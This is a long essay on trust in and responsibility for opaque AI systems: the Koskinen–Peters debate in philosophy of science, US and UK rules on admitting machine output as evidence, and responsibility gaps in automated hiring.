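A laboratory may have tested a classifier on thousands of images and have good grounds for expecting it to be right. Koskinen would still say the laboratory relies on it "blindly", because no accountable person understands how the classifier works.

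Part of her concern is about value judgements, which many philosophers think scientists can't avoid. Suppose a team counts tumours in tissue samples and has to decide whether missing one is worse than reporting one that isn't there. If a colleague sorts the samples by eye, the others can ask where she drew the line in doubtful cases and why, but if a network does it, training has set the line and nobody can say exactly where it is.

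She also worries about undetected errors. She describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues printed a small, round patch of psychedelic colours. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene as a toaster, whatever the lighting or camera angle. Scientists would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss an equally serious mistake that looked less absurd.

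Koskinen then considers whether existing philosophical accounts could repair the chain of trust. Computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque tools, but in her view it fails because it doesn't distinguish reliance from trust or say who is responsible. Other accounts treat a scientist and the instruments as one system. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble space telescope and its staff produce knowledge together, but that only the people are responsible, because someone has the job of making sure each piece of equipment works. This fits what happened when Hubble's images were blurred after its launch in 1990. Investigators found that the manufacturer had assembled a testing device incorrectly and, as a result, ground the main mirror to the wrong shape. With a neural network, there may be no one who could trace an error this way.

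Palermos and Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument can form a single extended agent, as long as the person could respond if something went wrong. The scientist who overlooks the less absurd error doesn't meet that condition. Andy Clark drops the condition, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too, since historians don't accept recollections without question. A scientist who uses a familiar microscope without thinking can still stop and explain it to her colleagues, or ask its makers to, but neither she nor the makers of an opaque network can explain the network.

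The argument depends heavily on what someone must understand about an instrument before she can take responsibility for it. Probably nobody understands every part of a large particle detector. Koskinen could reply that each part has someone who understands it, and that these people can trust one another. That seems true of a detector, but it makes her requirement easier to question, because it allows a team to take responsibility for something that no member fully understands.

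### What taking responsibility requires

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust between responsible people but denies that opaque tools prevent it. He first points out that much AI-based science uses readable models such as linear regression and decision trees, which don't raise the problem. For the rest, he distinguishes two things that taking responsibility for a system might require:

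- **Understanding:** the person fully understands how the system works internally.
- **Control:** the person can design, monitor and control the system so that its processing follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Opacity rules out meeting the first requirement but not the second. Developers can test a network, record its failures and restrict its use, and independent auditors can check their work. Peters thinks that Koskinen's argument needs the first requirement and that this requirement is too strong.

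One of his counterexamples is a three-year-old boy. Nobody fully understands the brain processes behind the boy's behaviour, yet his parents are commonly liable if he damages someone's property. So people can be liable for what they don't understand, but scientific trust needs more than liability. If the boy breaks a neighbour's window, his parents' duty to pay for it gives the neighbour no reason to believe his account of how it broke.

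Peters's other counterexample is the researcher herself. Koskinen agrees that researchers don't fully know their own thought processes or all the assumptions they work from. Peters argues that if taking responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility even for her own conclusions, which is absurd.

Koskinen's original article contains a reply to this. In science, a hidden thought process doesn't count as a justification. A chemist may guess a molecule's structure in a dream, but she has to defend it with measurements that others can examine, and that defence needn't resemble the dream. A claim from an opaque network may have no such independent defence, only a rough explanation of what the network did.

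Peters answers that researchers' stated reasons may also be rationalisations produced afterwards. Colleagues accept these reasons if they are plausible, consistent and in line with the data. Scientists could accept explanations of a network's outputs on similar terms, provided the explanations are faithful enough and people have tested the network.

### Reasons that others can examine

Koskinen replied to Peters later in 2024. In passages from her reply quoted in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024), she says that somebody must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications a study used and explain the criteria for individual cases. If other scientists know that a researcher can't do this, they have no rational grounds for trusting her choices. Scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, but Koskinen argues that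 explanation methods can't do this for an opaque network, and so don't provide reasons that justify its outputs.

Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. To justify it, she cites amyloid plaques (protein deposits) in a particular region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of all her previous classifications. Those are good reasons, even though nobody can inspect her thinking. An explanation system could likewise highlight the features that most influenced a network's output and report the network's training and accuracy.

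The comparison works well for training and accuracy, which are evidence that the radiologist or the network is reliable, but less well for the plaques. When the radiologist points to the plaques, she offers evidence about the patient, and a colleague can check that they are there and that they are a sign of the disease. A heat map shows which region affected the network's output. If that region contains plaques, a doctor can use them to argue for the diagnosis, but she would then be vouching for her own argument. If the network relied on a texture that no doctor recognises, she could not use even a perfectly faithful map to argue for the diagnosis.

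Peters also maintains that developers can find out whether an explanation is faithful. They can compare several explanation methods, hide the highlighted features and see whether the network does worse, create cases that differ in one feature, or add noise and check that the explanation stays the same. Changing an input and rerunning the network gives direct evidence about what affects its output, while agreement between methods is weaker evidence because similar methods can share a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns more generally that technical solutions alone are unlikely to address some of the risks AI poses to scientific knowledge.

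Peters denies that he treated reliability as sufficient. He also expects developers to design the model with scientists, have experts validate it, keep monitoring it, and provide explanations that are understandable and faithful enough for the purpose. He concedes that current explanation methods may fall far short of this standard. On his own view, scientists may not yet be entitled to trust the developers of some opaque systems they already use.

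He adds that all empirical science involves uncertainty, so some uncertainty about how a network works shouldn't rule out trust. But these are different kinds of uncertainty. A drug trial may leave it uncertain whether the drug works, but everyone can see from its published data and methods what the conclusion rests on. With an opaque classifier, people may also be unsure what the conclusion rests on. Peters's suggestion that trust comes in degrees handles this better, because a team could trust a result somewhat less when nobody can explain part of its basis, without having to reject it.

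Peters and Koskinen also disagree about developers. Peters worries that Koskinen's view would let companies escape responsibility by pleading that their systems are opaque. Koskinen answers that developers may be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools they can't take informed epistemic responsibility for. Peters replies that they are epistemically responsible too, because they choose the training data, the tests and the corrections. Their positions are partly compatible, because a company can have a duty to make its system dependable, as Peters argues, even if it can't explain the system's results, which is Koskinen's point.

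### Are people as opaque as machines?

Peters's replies rely on a comparison between hidden human thinking and hidden computation, which he had examined earlier in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022). There he criticises what he calls the equal opacity argument. According to this argument, people can't fully and accurately explain what caused their decisions, others accept their simplified reasons anyway, and demanding more from machines would be a double standard.

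Supporters of the argument cite experiments such as one by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Peters accepts that people often lack direct access to the causes of their decisions, but he argues that giving a reason tends to change what a person does next. Suppose a biologist says she classified a cell as diseased because its nucleus was enlarged. She has committed to that criterion, so she is more likely to apply it to the next cell, and her colleagues can object if she doesn't. Her statement becomes a better guide to her decisions even if it was wrong about the first one. By contrast, a LIME explanation that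 a network relied on the size of the nucleus doesn't affect how the network classifies the next cell. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes significantly more transparent than those of AI systems.

This doesn't contradict his replies to Koskinen, although they stress how much people and machines have in common. The earlier paper compares one person with one AI system and expressly leaves aside combinations of the two. He addresses the difference in the first reply, saying that developers can do for a network what researchers do for themselves. If an explanation shows that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, the developers can remove the feature, retrain the network and test it again.

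They fit together less comfortably in practice. The biologist can start applying her stated criterion at once, and her colleagues can question her the same day. A scientist who downloads a network usually can't retrain it, and retraining may change other outputs in ways nobody can explain. Self-regulation also gives Koskinen an answer to the example of the opaque researcher, because it is a reason to trust a person's stated criteria whether or not she understands her own mind. So unless developers do correct their systems in response to explanations, Peters's earlier paper helps Koskinen more than Peters acknowledges in his replies.

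### The test of protein structures

Koskinen and Peters agree that science needs trust between responsible people, and neither thinks a scientist's private reasoning has to be fully transparent. They disagree about whether someone can take responsibility for a result by showing that the tool was well made and well tested, or whether somebody must also be able to explain the basis of the individual result. Protein research is a useful test case because scientists use the same opaque tool in several ways.

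AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. It also gives each part of the prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. A public database contains more than 200 million of its predictions, far more shapes than laboratories have measured.

A crystallographer can use a prediction from AlphaFold to help her measure a protein's shape. She fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and records how it scatters them. The recordings alone don't give her the shape, so she starts with the predicted one and adjusts it until it fits them. Crystallographers hold back a small share of the recordings, often about 5 percent, and check whether the finished shape predicts them. A badly wrong starting point would normally lead to a poor fit. She can therefore vouch for the finished shape by citing the recordings, regardless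 of how AlphaFold produced the starting point.

Both sides accept using an opaque network to come up with a hypothesis that scientists then justify separately. Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm in this case. The diabetes researchers whom Oh discusses justified their hypothesis separately by measuring the distance between islets and fat cells. A Lean proof also provides a separate justification.

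Suppose a biologist argues that a drug could fit into a pocket in a protein whose shape nobody has measured. Her only evidence for the pocket is a prediction by the neural network AlphaFold, with a high confidence score. She can cite AlphaFold's results in CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. She can also report how often predictions with similar scores have matched later measurements. But nobody can fully explain why the network predicted a pocket there.

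Peters's second requirement, control, seems to be enough for a modest claim. The biologist can vouch that AlphaFold predicts the pocket and that such predictions are usually accurate, and her colleagues can check both. However, this defence rests on comparisons with measurements and hardly at all on post-hoc explanations, which play a large part in Peters's replies. It also covers only the uses that have been tested. AlphaFold's developers warn that they haven't validated it for predicting the effects of mutations, so a biologist who used it to show that a mutation made a protein unstable couldn't rely on their tests.

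Koskinen's worry applies again when scientists build on many such results. Suppose 95 percent of predictions of a certain kind are right, and an argument needs ten of them to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A reader who sees ten well-supported predictions might easily think the conclusion is safer than that. Comparisons with measurements may also overstate the predictions' accuracy, because laboratories tend to measure proteins that are easier to crystallise or that interest many researchers.

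Her argument is strongest where there is nothing to measure. Suppose sociologists use a network to classify ten million online posts as hostile or friendly. They can compare a sample with human readers' judgements, but the readers will disagree about irony and insults between friends. A human reader can state a rule for such posts and stick to it, and others can object that the rule treats some groups unfairly. If the network does the sorting, the sociologists may know that it agrees with readers 90 percent of the time but not what rule it followed in the remaining cases. They could publish the results as an estimate of what most readers would say, but would have trouble defending them as a measure of hostility.

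### Who checks the checkers?

More recent work shifts the focus from individual results to the tools and institutions around them. Žliobaitė (2025) treats AI methods as learned measurement instruments. An ordinary instrument applies a fixed rule based on physics, such as the relation between temperature and the length of a column of mercury. A learned instrument gets its rule from data, and Žliobaitė notes that this challenges the usual assumptions about uncertainty and about who is responsible for a measurement. Somebody therefore has to answer for the training data as well as the device. AlphaFold's training data include protein structures that thousands of scientists measured and published over several decades, so its users depend on those scientists too.

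Peters's position also requires trustworthy people to carry out the tests and audits, which is harder to ensure if they use opaque tools themselves. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) examines automated tools for assessing research, which have attracted more interest as journals run short of reviewers and AI-fabricated papers appear. Lee cautions that scientists have often taken signs of credibility out of context and used them for purposes they don't suit, and that AI evaluation tools are particularly prone to this misuse. For example, an editor might use a program tested only for finding arithmetic mistakes to judge whether a whole paper is sound. If she accepted a paper because the program found nothing wrong, readers would trust that it had been properly reviewed when nobody had checked its methods or reasoning.

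## When do courts accept machine output as evidence?

A judge has to decide before or during a trial whether the jury may hear a scientific result, even if scientists still disagree about it. Courts test a witness's claims mainly through cross-examination by the other side's lawyer. If a radiologist testifies that a scan shows a tumour, the lawyer can ask how clear the image was, what else the shadow might be, and how often she has been wrong. If the evidence is a printout from an AI system that classified the scan, the lawyer has nobody to question unless someone who understands the system testifies.

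The rule against hearsay generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it was true, because the other side can't question the speaker. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a hearsay statement has to come from a person, so a program's output usually falls outside the rule. A police officer who couldn't repeat a neighbour's accusation might be able to testify that a face recognition program had picked out the defendant. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

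### What Rule 702 requires of an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already sets conditions for expert witnesses. The party that calls an expert must show that she is qualified, and that more likely than not:

- her specialist knowledge will help the judge or jury,
- her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- her opinion applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

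The last two conditions separate the reliability of the tool from the reliability of a particular output. Reading scans may be a reliable method, but a radiologist who reads one that is too blurred has not applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested what judges might consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it. Some states use the older *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field.

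These tests also apply when an expert relies on AI. Meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discuss two state cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which courts applied the *Frye* test and found no evidence that the AI methods were generally accepted. In *Weber*, a New York case from 2024, a financial expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed. The judge had court staff put one investment question to Copilot on three computers, and the answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The differences were small, but a calculation should give the same answer every time, and the expert couldn't show how he had obtained his.

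### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The proposed rule would apply the four conditions above to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a human witness. The published version exempted simple scientific instruments. According to the National Law Review, the Committee voted 8 to 1 for publication, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

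The judiciary published the rule in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The Committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The Committee then replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" in the draft, so that the rule would not cover emails and faxes, and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. Under the revised draft, a party would have to give the other side fair notice that it planned to use AI-generated evidence. It would also have to provide an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the output, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The expert might satisfy the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury.

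On 7 May 2026, the Committee decided not to publish this version yet and to consult technical experts and practising lawyers about it in the autumn. Some accounts, including the National Law Review's, attribute the decision to the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committees. The Standing Committee's report (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026) records only that the Advisory Committee was still considering the rule.

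When the experts met the Committee in Boston on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are edging towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules. Rule 707 is still a draft, so no federal court has to follow it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

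### Is there a gap to close?

The Department of Justice opposes adopting Rule 707. It told the Committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require one. In testimony included in a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing packet, a witness reported searching for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and finding none as of January 2026.

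Federal public defenders disagreed, saying such evidence was already reaching their cases. One of them, Nicole Owens, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if investigators feed it into an AI tool that infers who the key contacts were, the result is the kind of opinion an expert would normally give. A search of reported cases could easily miss such evidence, because judges don't write an opinion about every piece of evidence they admit, especially if nobody objects.

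Other critics accepted the aim but disliked the wording. The American Association for Justice feared that the published version would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The Washington Legal Foundation made nearly the opposite complaint in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. This concern is reasonable for the published version, because a rule on how to admit AI evidence without an expert might encourage parties to do without one. The revised draft reduces this risk by ordinarily requiring an expert, but that increases the cost, and commentators had already warned that higher costs would favour wealthy litigants.

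Suppliers may also refuse to cooperate. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best forensic tools are proprietary, and a reliability hearing would probably require their makers to disclose error rates, training data and validation studies. If they refused, a court might exclude an accurate result. That would be hard on a party who needed the result, but she can hardly expect a jury to rely on a tool if the other side can't examine the evidence that it works.

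Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) outlines law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to change the definition of hearsay instead. The current definition leaves a gap because a non-expert can testify about what an AI system "told" him but generally can't repeat what another person told him. Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay too, so courts would exclude them by default but could use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

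Bellin's approach would immediately bar testimony that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, without a hearing on how ChatGPT works. The Advisory Committee thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But courts already admit some statements by people whom nobody can question, such as a dying man who names his killer, because the circumstances are supposed to make the statements trustworthy. The harder problem for Bellin is that these exceptions rest on ideas about human motives. A dying man may have little reason to lie, but nothing comparable shows when a neural network is likely to be right, so judges would probably still need validation studies. His proposal would also have to define AI, which has been one of the main difficulties with Rule 707.

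### A risk score at sentencing

Courts had to deal with opaque programs well before anyone drafted Rule 707. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from the police. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin compared with a list of three rules. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings among his reasons and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

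Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't challenge the scores, because the supplier treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that the scores depended on his criminal record and his answers to questions, and that he could check whether the report had these right.

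Being able to check the inputs was useful to Loomis, since long questionnaires often contain mistakes. But it couldn't show him whether the tool weighted the inputs sensibly, or how much a mistake would have changed his score. For example, he could verify that the form gave his age correctly, but not how many points it had added.

The court did restrict how judges could use the scores. They could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores also had to carry written warnings, including that:

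- the supplier had not disclosed how it weighted the factors,
- the scores described groups of offenders, not the particular person,
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and
- some studies suggested that it rated too many minority offenders as high-risk.

These warnings describe serious gaps in the evidence, but the judge must decide what to do about them. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool locally doesn't know whether to lower the risk estimate, raise it or ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked, and the court had refused to let the supplier file a brief.

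Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis even if Wisconsin had adopted it, because the rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing. Sentencing judges may consider a wide range of information that a jury would never hear.

### Access to source code

At trial, defendants have had more success getting access to the program. In New Jersey, prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with a fatal shooting in 2017, relying partly on DNA from a handgun and a ski mask. The samples contained DNA from several people, so the state used TrueAllele, a program that interprets such mixtures. It calculates how much more probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for a positive result in the screening clinic.

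Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that their experts could look for errors. The supplier, Cybergenetics, regarded the code as a trade secret and would let them inspect it only under strict conditions. It also argued that they didn't need the code, because dozens of validation studies had shown that the program worked.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the state to provide the code under a protective order to keep it confidential. The court reasoned that the validation studies were not enough because only independent scrutiny of the code could show whether the program carried out the science correctly. Errors in similar software supported this view. A defence expert who read the code of another DNA program, built by New York City's laboratory, found that it sometimes discarded data in a way the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained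 that this did not materially affect its results.

Disclosing source code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find an error. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour, one person would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read them, so an expert would have to concentrate on the parts most likely to matter. Even so, reading the code can reveal a mistake that affects only rare kinds of sample, which validation studies might never have included.

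New York's highest court took a different view of the same program in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It found that scientists generally accepted the program, and it upheld a murder conviction although the defence had not seen the code. The defendant had also argued that the code was the witness against him, which would have given him a constitutional right to confront it. The court replied that the witness was the program's human developer, who had testified and answered questions.

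The defence can cross-examine a developer who testifies, but he may not know about his program's faults, and he has a financial interest in its success. The New Jersey approach lets the defence check his answers. Source code would be much less useful for a neural network, though, because most of what the network does depends on learned weights rather than on the instructions programmers write to train and run it.

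### The Post Office prosecutions

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in British post offices, based on figures from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, though many of the shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions, for offences such as theft and false accounting.

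Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and Fujitsu's engineers could investigate its errors. They kept records of known bugs, and some staff could change branch accounts remotely. The sub-postmasters could not see these records, only the totals on their screens, so the system was far more opaque to them than to the people who maintained it.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repealing this section because it was cumbersome and, as computers grew more complex, hard to comply with. After the repeal, courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

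The presumption that a machine was working properly may be reasonable for a speedometer, since most of them work and a driver can have his tested. A sub-postmaster could rebut it only with evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was prosecuting her, held that evidence. She had to show a reason for requesting the error records, and she needed the records to do so.

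Even when a human witness testifies about a machine's output, cross-examination works much less well if the lawyer doesn't know what to ask about. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence about Horizon, and her lawyers cross-examined him. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had given evidence for several prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about.

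Hundreds of sub-postmasters sued, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software. Many prosecutions now include text messages, photographs or location data. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and server was working, the old problems with section 69 would return on a much larger scale. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed a more targeted approach, in which anyone relying on a computer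 record would first disclose the system's known errors, changes and security audits. This would have addressed the central problem in the Horizon cases, where these records existed but the defendants didn't have them.

### An expert and his prompt

A lawyer can also cross-examine an expert about how he used AI, if she can find out what he did. In 2026, victims of an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Texas, took their lawsuit against the manufacturer 3M to trial. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers accused 3M's expert, Jason Autenrieth, of using ChatGPT to create more than 80 percent of his report. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

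The 80 percent figure is the plaintiffs' claim, and by itself it would prove little, because an expert might reach his own conclusions and then have a language model draft most of the text. The prompt is more damaging because it specifies the conclusion in advance. With that prompt, a language model would probably argue that 3M was blameless whether or not that was true, so the argument's existence is hardly evidence either way. Its reasons might still be good, but the expert would have to defend them himself.

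To make this point, the lawyers needed a record of the prompt and a witness who had put his name to the report, but nobody needed to understand ChatGPT. Rule 707 would not have applied, because 3M offered the conclusions through an expert, whose methods Rule 702 already covers. Baker Botts notes that only a handful of courts have decided whether an expert's prompts and other AI-related work can enter the record. If experts can keep their prompts private or delete them, the other side may never be able to ask such questions.

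### Must anyone explain the output?

None of these courts required an explanation of how a program reached a particular output. The Wisconsin court let Loomis check the inputs and warned judges about the program's limitations, while the New Jersey court ordered disclosure of the program. The New York court relied on the developer's testimony and scientific acceptance, and the English courts presumed that the computer was working.

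In its draft note to Rule 707, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert can overcome this problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The Committee starts from something like the demand for transparency but accepts reliability as a substitute, much as computational reliabilism does.

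A low error rate can still mislead a jury. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches only one in 10,000 unrelated people, and the police compare a photograph of a robber with a million driving licences. They should expect about 100 false matches. If the robber's licence is among the million and the program finds it, there will be about 101 matches, so a match alone gives each person only about a 1 percent chance of being the robber. A match would be much stronger evidence if the police had compared the photograph with just one suspect whom they had found by other means.

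The draft note addresses part of this problem with questions about whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system. Access would give the defence something close to cross-examination. Its expert could submit other photographs of the defendant, or slightly darken the robber's photograph, and see whether the match disappeared. This could show the jury how easily the program might have picked someone else, though it would not explain the original match.

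The Committee recognised that jurors might still trust a machine too much. In its draft note, it recommends that judges consider telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it. The law had required courts to make almost the same assumption in the Horizon cases.

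## Does a user need an explanation to be responsible?

Courts mostly ask whether a program's output is reliable enough to use. When a user acts on a wrong output and harms someone else, a moral question also arises about whether the user deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that she often can't deserve it unless she had an explanation of the output. If they are right, an organisation could have its staff sign every decision and still have nobody morally responsible for the bad ones.

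### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because one of them could have predicted or controlled it. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either of them when a machine learns from experience, because the maker can't foresee everything it will learn and the operator doesn't have enough control over it. In his view, society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

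Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because an opaque system rated him low-risk, and he dies. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for his death. There is a moral accountability gap if the doctor can't explain her decision to his family, and a public accountability gap if the health authority that chose the system can't explain that choice to citizens. There is an active responsibility gap if doctors who use the system become less able to do what their profession requires. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, stress that the problem in medicine is wider than finding someone to blame.

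An explanation would help the doctor face the family, since she needs reasons to give them, but it is less obvious why she would need an explanation to deserve blame.

### Why the developers may not be to blame

*From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that closing the culpability gap often requires explanations. In its example, a company's automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If a manager had rejected her for that reason, he would be to blame. But the system excluded her, and it isn't clear that any person did.

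Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. The first is that a person who expects blame for a bad decision has an incentive to take care over it. The second is justice. Someone harmed by an earthquake has nobody to resent, and it seems wrong for April to be in the same position when many people helped to build and run the system that harmed her. They argue that a victim of discrimination should be able to demand an apology and amends from a person who wronged her, as well as an explanation and an admission that it was a mistake, though they accept that this is open to debate.

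The obvious people to blame are those who built or bought the system. They didn't reject April themselves, so their responsibility would be indirect, like that of a drunk driver who could no longer control his car but chose to drink. Baum and colleagues see several obstacles to blaming them in this way:

- **Many hands.** So many people contributed that it may be impossible to find out who is at fault. It may even be that none of them is, if each contribution was harmless by itself. Companies can also use the confusion to avoid blame.
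- **Lack of foresight.** A well-tested system can still fail when the details of a case combine in an unusual way. Developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they can't easily test for bias against people who have them.
- **Doing one's best.** The least biased system that anyone could build might still treat a small group unfairly, such as Black queer women from poor families. Developers who built it would have done nothing wrong.

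These obstacles don't excuse a supplier that skipped an obvious test. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that companies can share the blame if they should have done more. They show that indirect responsibility can fail, but not how often it does.

They conclude that high-stakes decisions often need a human in the loop, a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. They make exceptions where the stakes are low, as with film recommendations, or where a person has no time to step in, as when a self-driving car has to brake.

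### What Herbert could have known

Suppose the company now lets its human resources manager, Herbert, make the final decision. The system's bias leads it to recommend rejecting April, and Herbert follows the recommendation. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so he reasonably believes it is unbiased.

Baum and colleagues apply the epistemic condition, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. If a woman turns on a light and, through a freak wiring fault, electrocutes her neighbour, she knows she is turning on a light but isn't responsible for the electrocution, because she couldn't have known she was causing it. Herbert likewise knows he is rejecting April's application but has no way to know he is discriminating against her. He isn't to blame for his ignorance either, because he had good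 grounds for trusting the system. Adding a human to the process has therefore not closed the responsibility gap.

An explanation could change this. If it listed April's race among the factors, Herbert would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating. A system may also discriminate through proxies, innocent-looking details that correlate with race. If the explanation listed April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university was a historically Black one and the postcode a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system had rated similar candidates. He still might not be sure, but he would be in a position to know that following the recommendation could well be discriminatory.

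This depends on what Herbert already knows. If nobody had told him that such systems can discriminate through proxies, the list might mean nothing to him. Baum and colleagues suggest that the blame might then lie with whoever should have trained him.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and ranks April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale and more relevant experience than most candidates, speaks a foreign language, and has worked abroad. These are good but not decisive reasons for ranking her there. The system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three.

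The system may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as a tendency for people with April's combination of strengths to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He can't steer his decision towards his goal, even a bad one. If he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he wouldn't know whether to keep April or drop her.

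Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because the system can improve Herbert's decision only by disagreeing with him. When it does, he cannot decide responsibly without an explanation.

They want the system to give Herbert reasons, because people normally settle disagreements by comparing reasons. They use "reason" to mean a piece of information that the system relied on, whether or not it is true. An explanation should give the most important reasons and show whether each counted for or against the candidate, and how strongly. Herbert can then find out whether he and the system disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what a fact implies.

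In their most elaborate example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, and also as a sign that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree now has no value but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be good for business. A counterfactual explanation would tell him only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, so he would have to work out which role the bribe had played.

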